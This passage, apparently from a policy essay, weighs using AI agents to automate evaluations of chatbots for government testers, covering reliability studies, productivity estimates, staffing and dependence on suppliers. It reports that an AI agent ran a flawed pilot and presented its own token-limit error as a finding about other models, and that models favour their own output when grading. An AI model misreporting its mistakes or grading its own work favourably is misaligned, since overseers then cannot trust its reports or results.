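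*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same trial, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. If the same thing happened in a chatbot test, a chatbot that answers 80% of questions correctly would appear to score 0.78 × 80%, or about 62%, and the ministry might cancel a good contract. A person who knew to check for blank answers would find the mistake in minutes.

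Other evidence supports this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot, and Epoch AI's newsletter added that AI "will claim otherwise". The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, a model since replaced, met every criterion on only 3% of 91 long office projects. These results are already becoming outdated. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate their own chart-making.

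Agents can speed up people who check the agents' work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave researchers eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot with a single task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI.

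Even so, the figure allows a rough estimate. If half of a tester's time goes on programming and data analysis, and agents make that half 1.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/1.8, or 78%, of the original time. That saves the work of nearly two of the eight testers. If agents did that half perfectly and instantly, they would save four. The other half is talking to ministries, deciding which failures matter, listening to nurses and marking answers in local languages, where automated judges have been least reliable.

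The savings would also come from cutting the wrong posts. Beginners usually learn by doing the programming and data cleaning that agents do best. An institution that stopped hiring them would save money for two years and then have nobody able to spot a wrong token limit. It would be wiser to keep the eight posts and use the agents to run more tests, with each beginner checking an agent's work against a sample done by hand.

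Agents also bring a new form of methodological dependence. The companies that sell the best agents also make many of the models under test, so a supplier's product would help write the questions, run them and mark its own answers. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The supplier can raise its prices or change the agent between annual tests, and a foreign government can cut off access, as happened in June 2026. A donor's foreign consultants at least had to be in the country to run a survey, and local staff could watch them work.

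An institution can limit this dependence at modest cost. It can use one company's agent to test another company's model, keep the code and records of every test on its own machines, and rerun part of each test with an open-weight agent. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. That gap is tolerable for an agent that sends questions to a chatbot and counts the replies. People should still mark a random sample of answers by hand in every language. For two languages and 2,000 answers, the marking costs about $2,100 a test, which even an institution reduced to two people by the loss of a grant that supplied 80% of its funding could afford.
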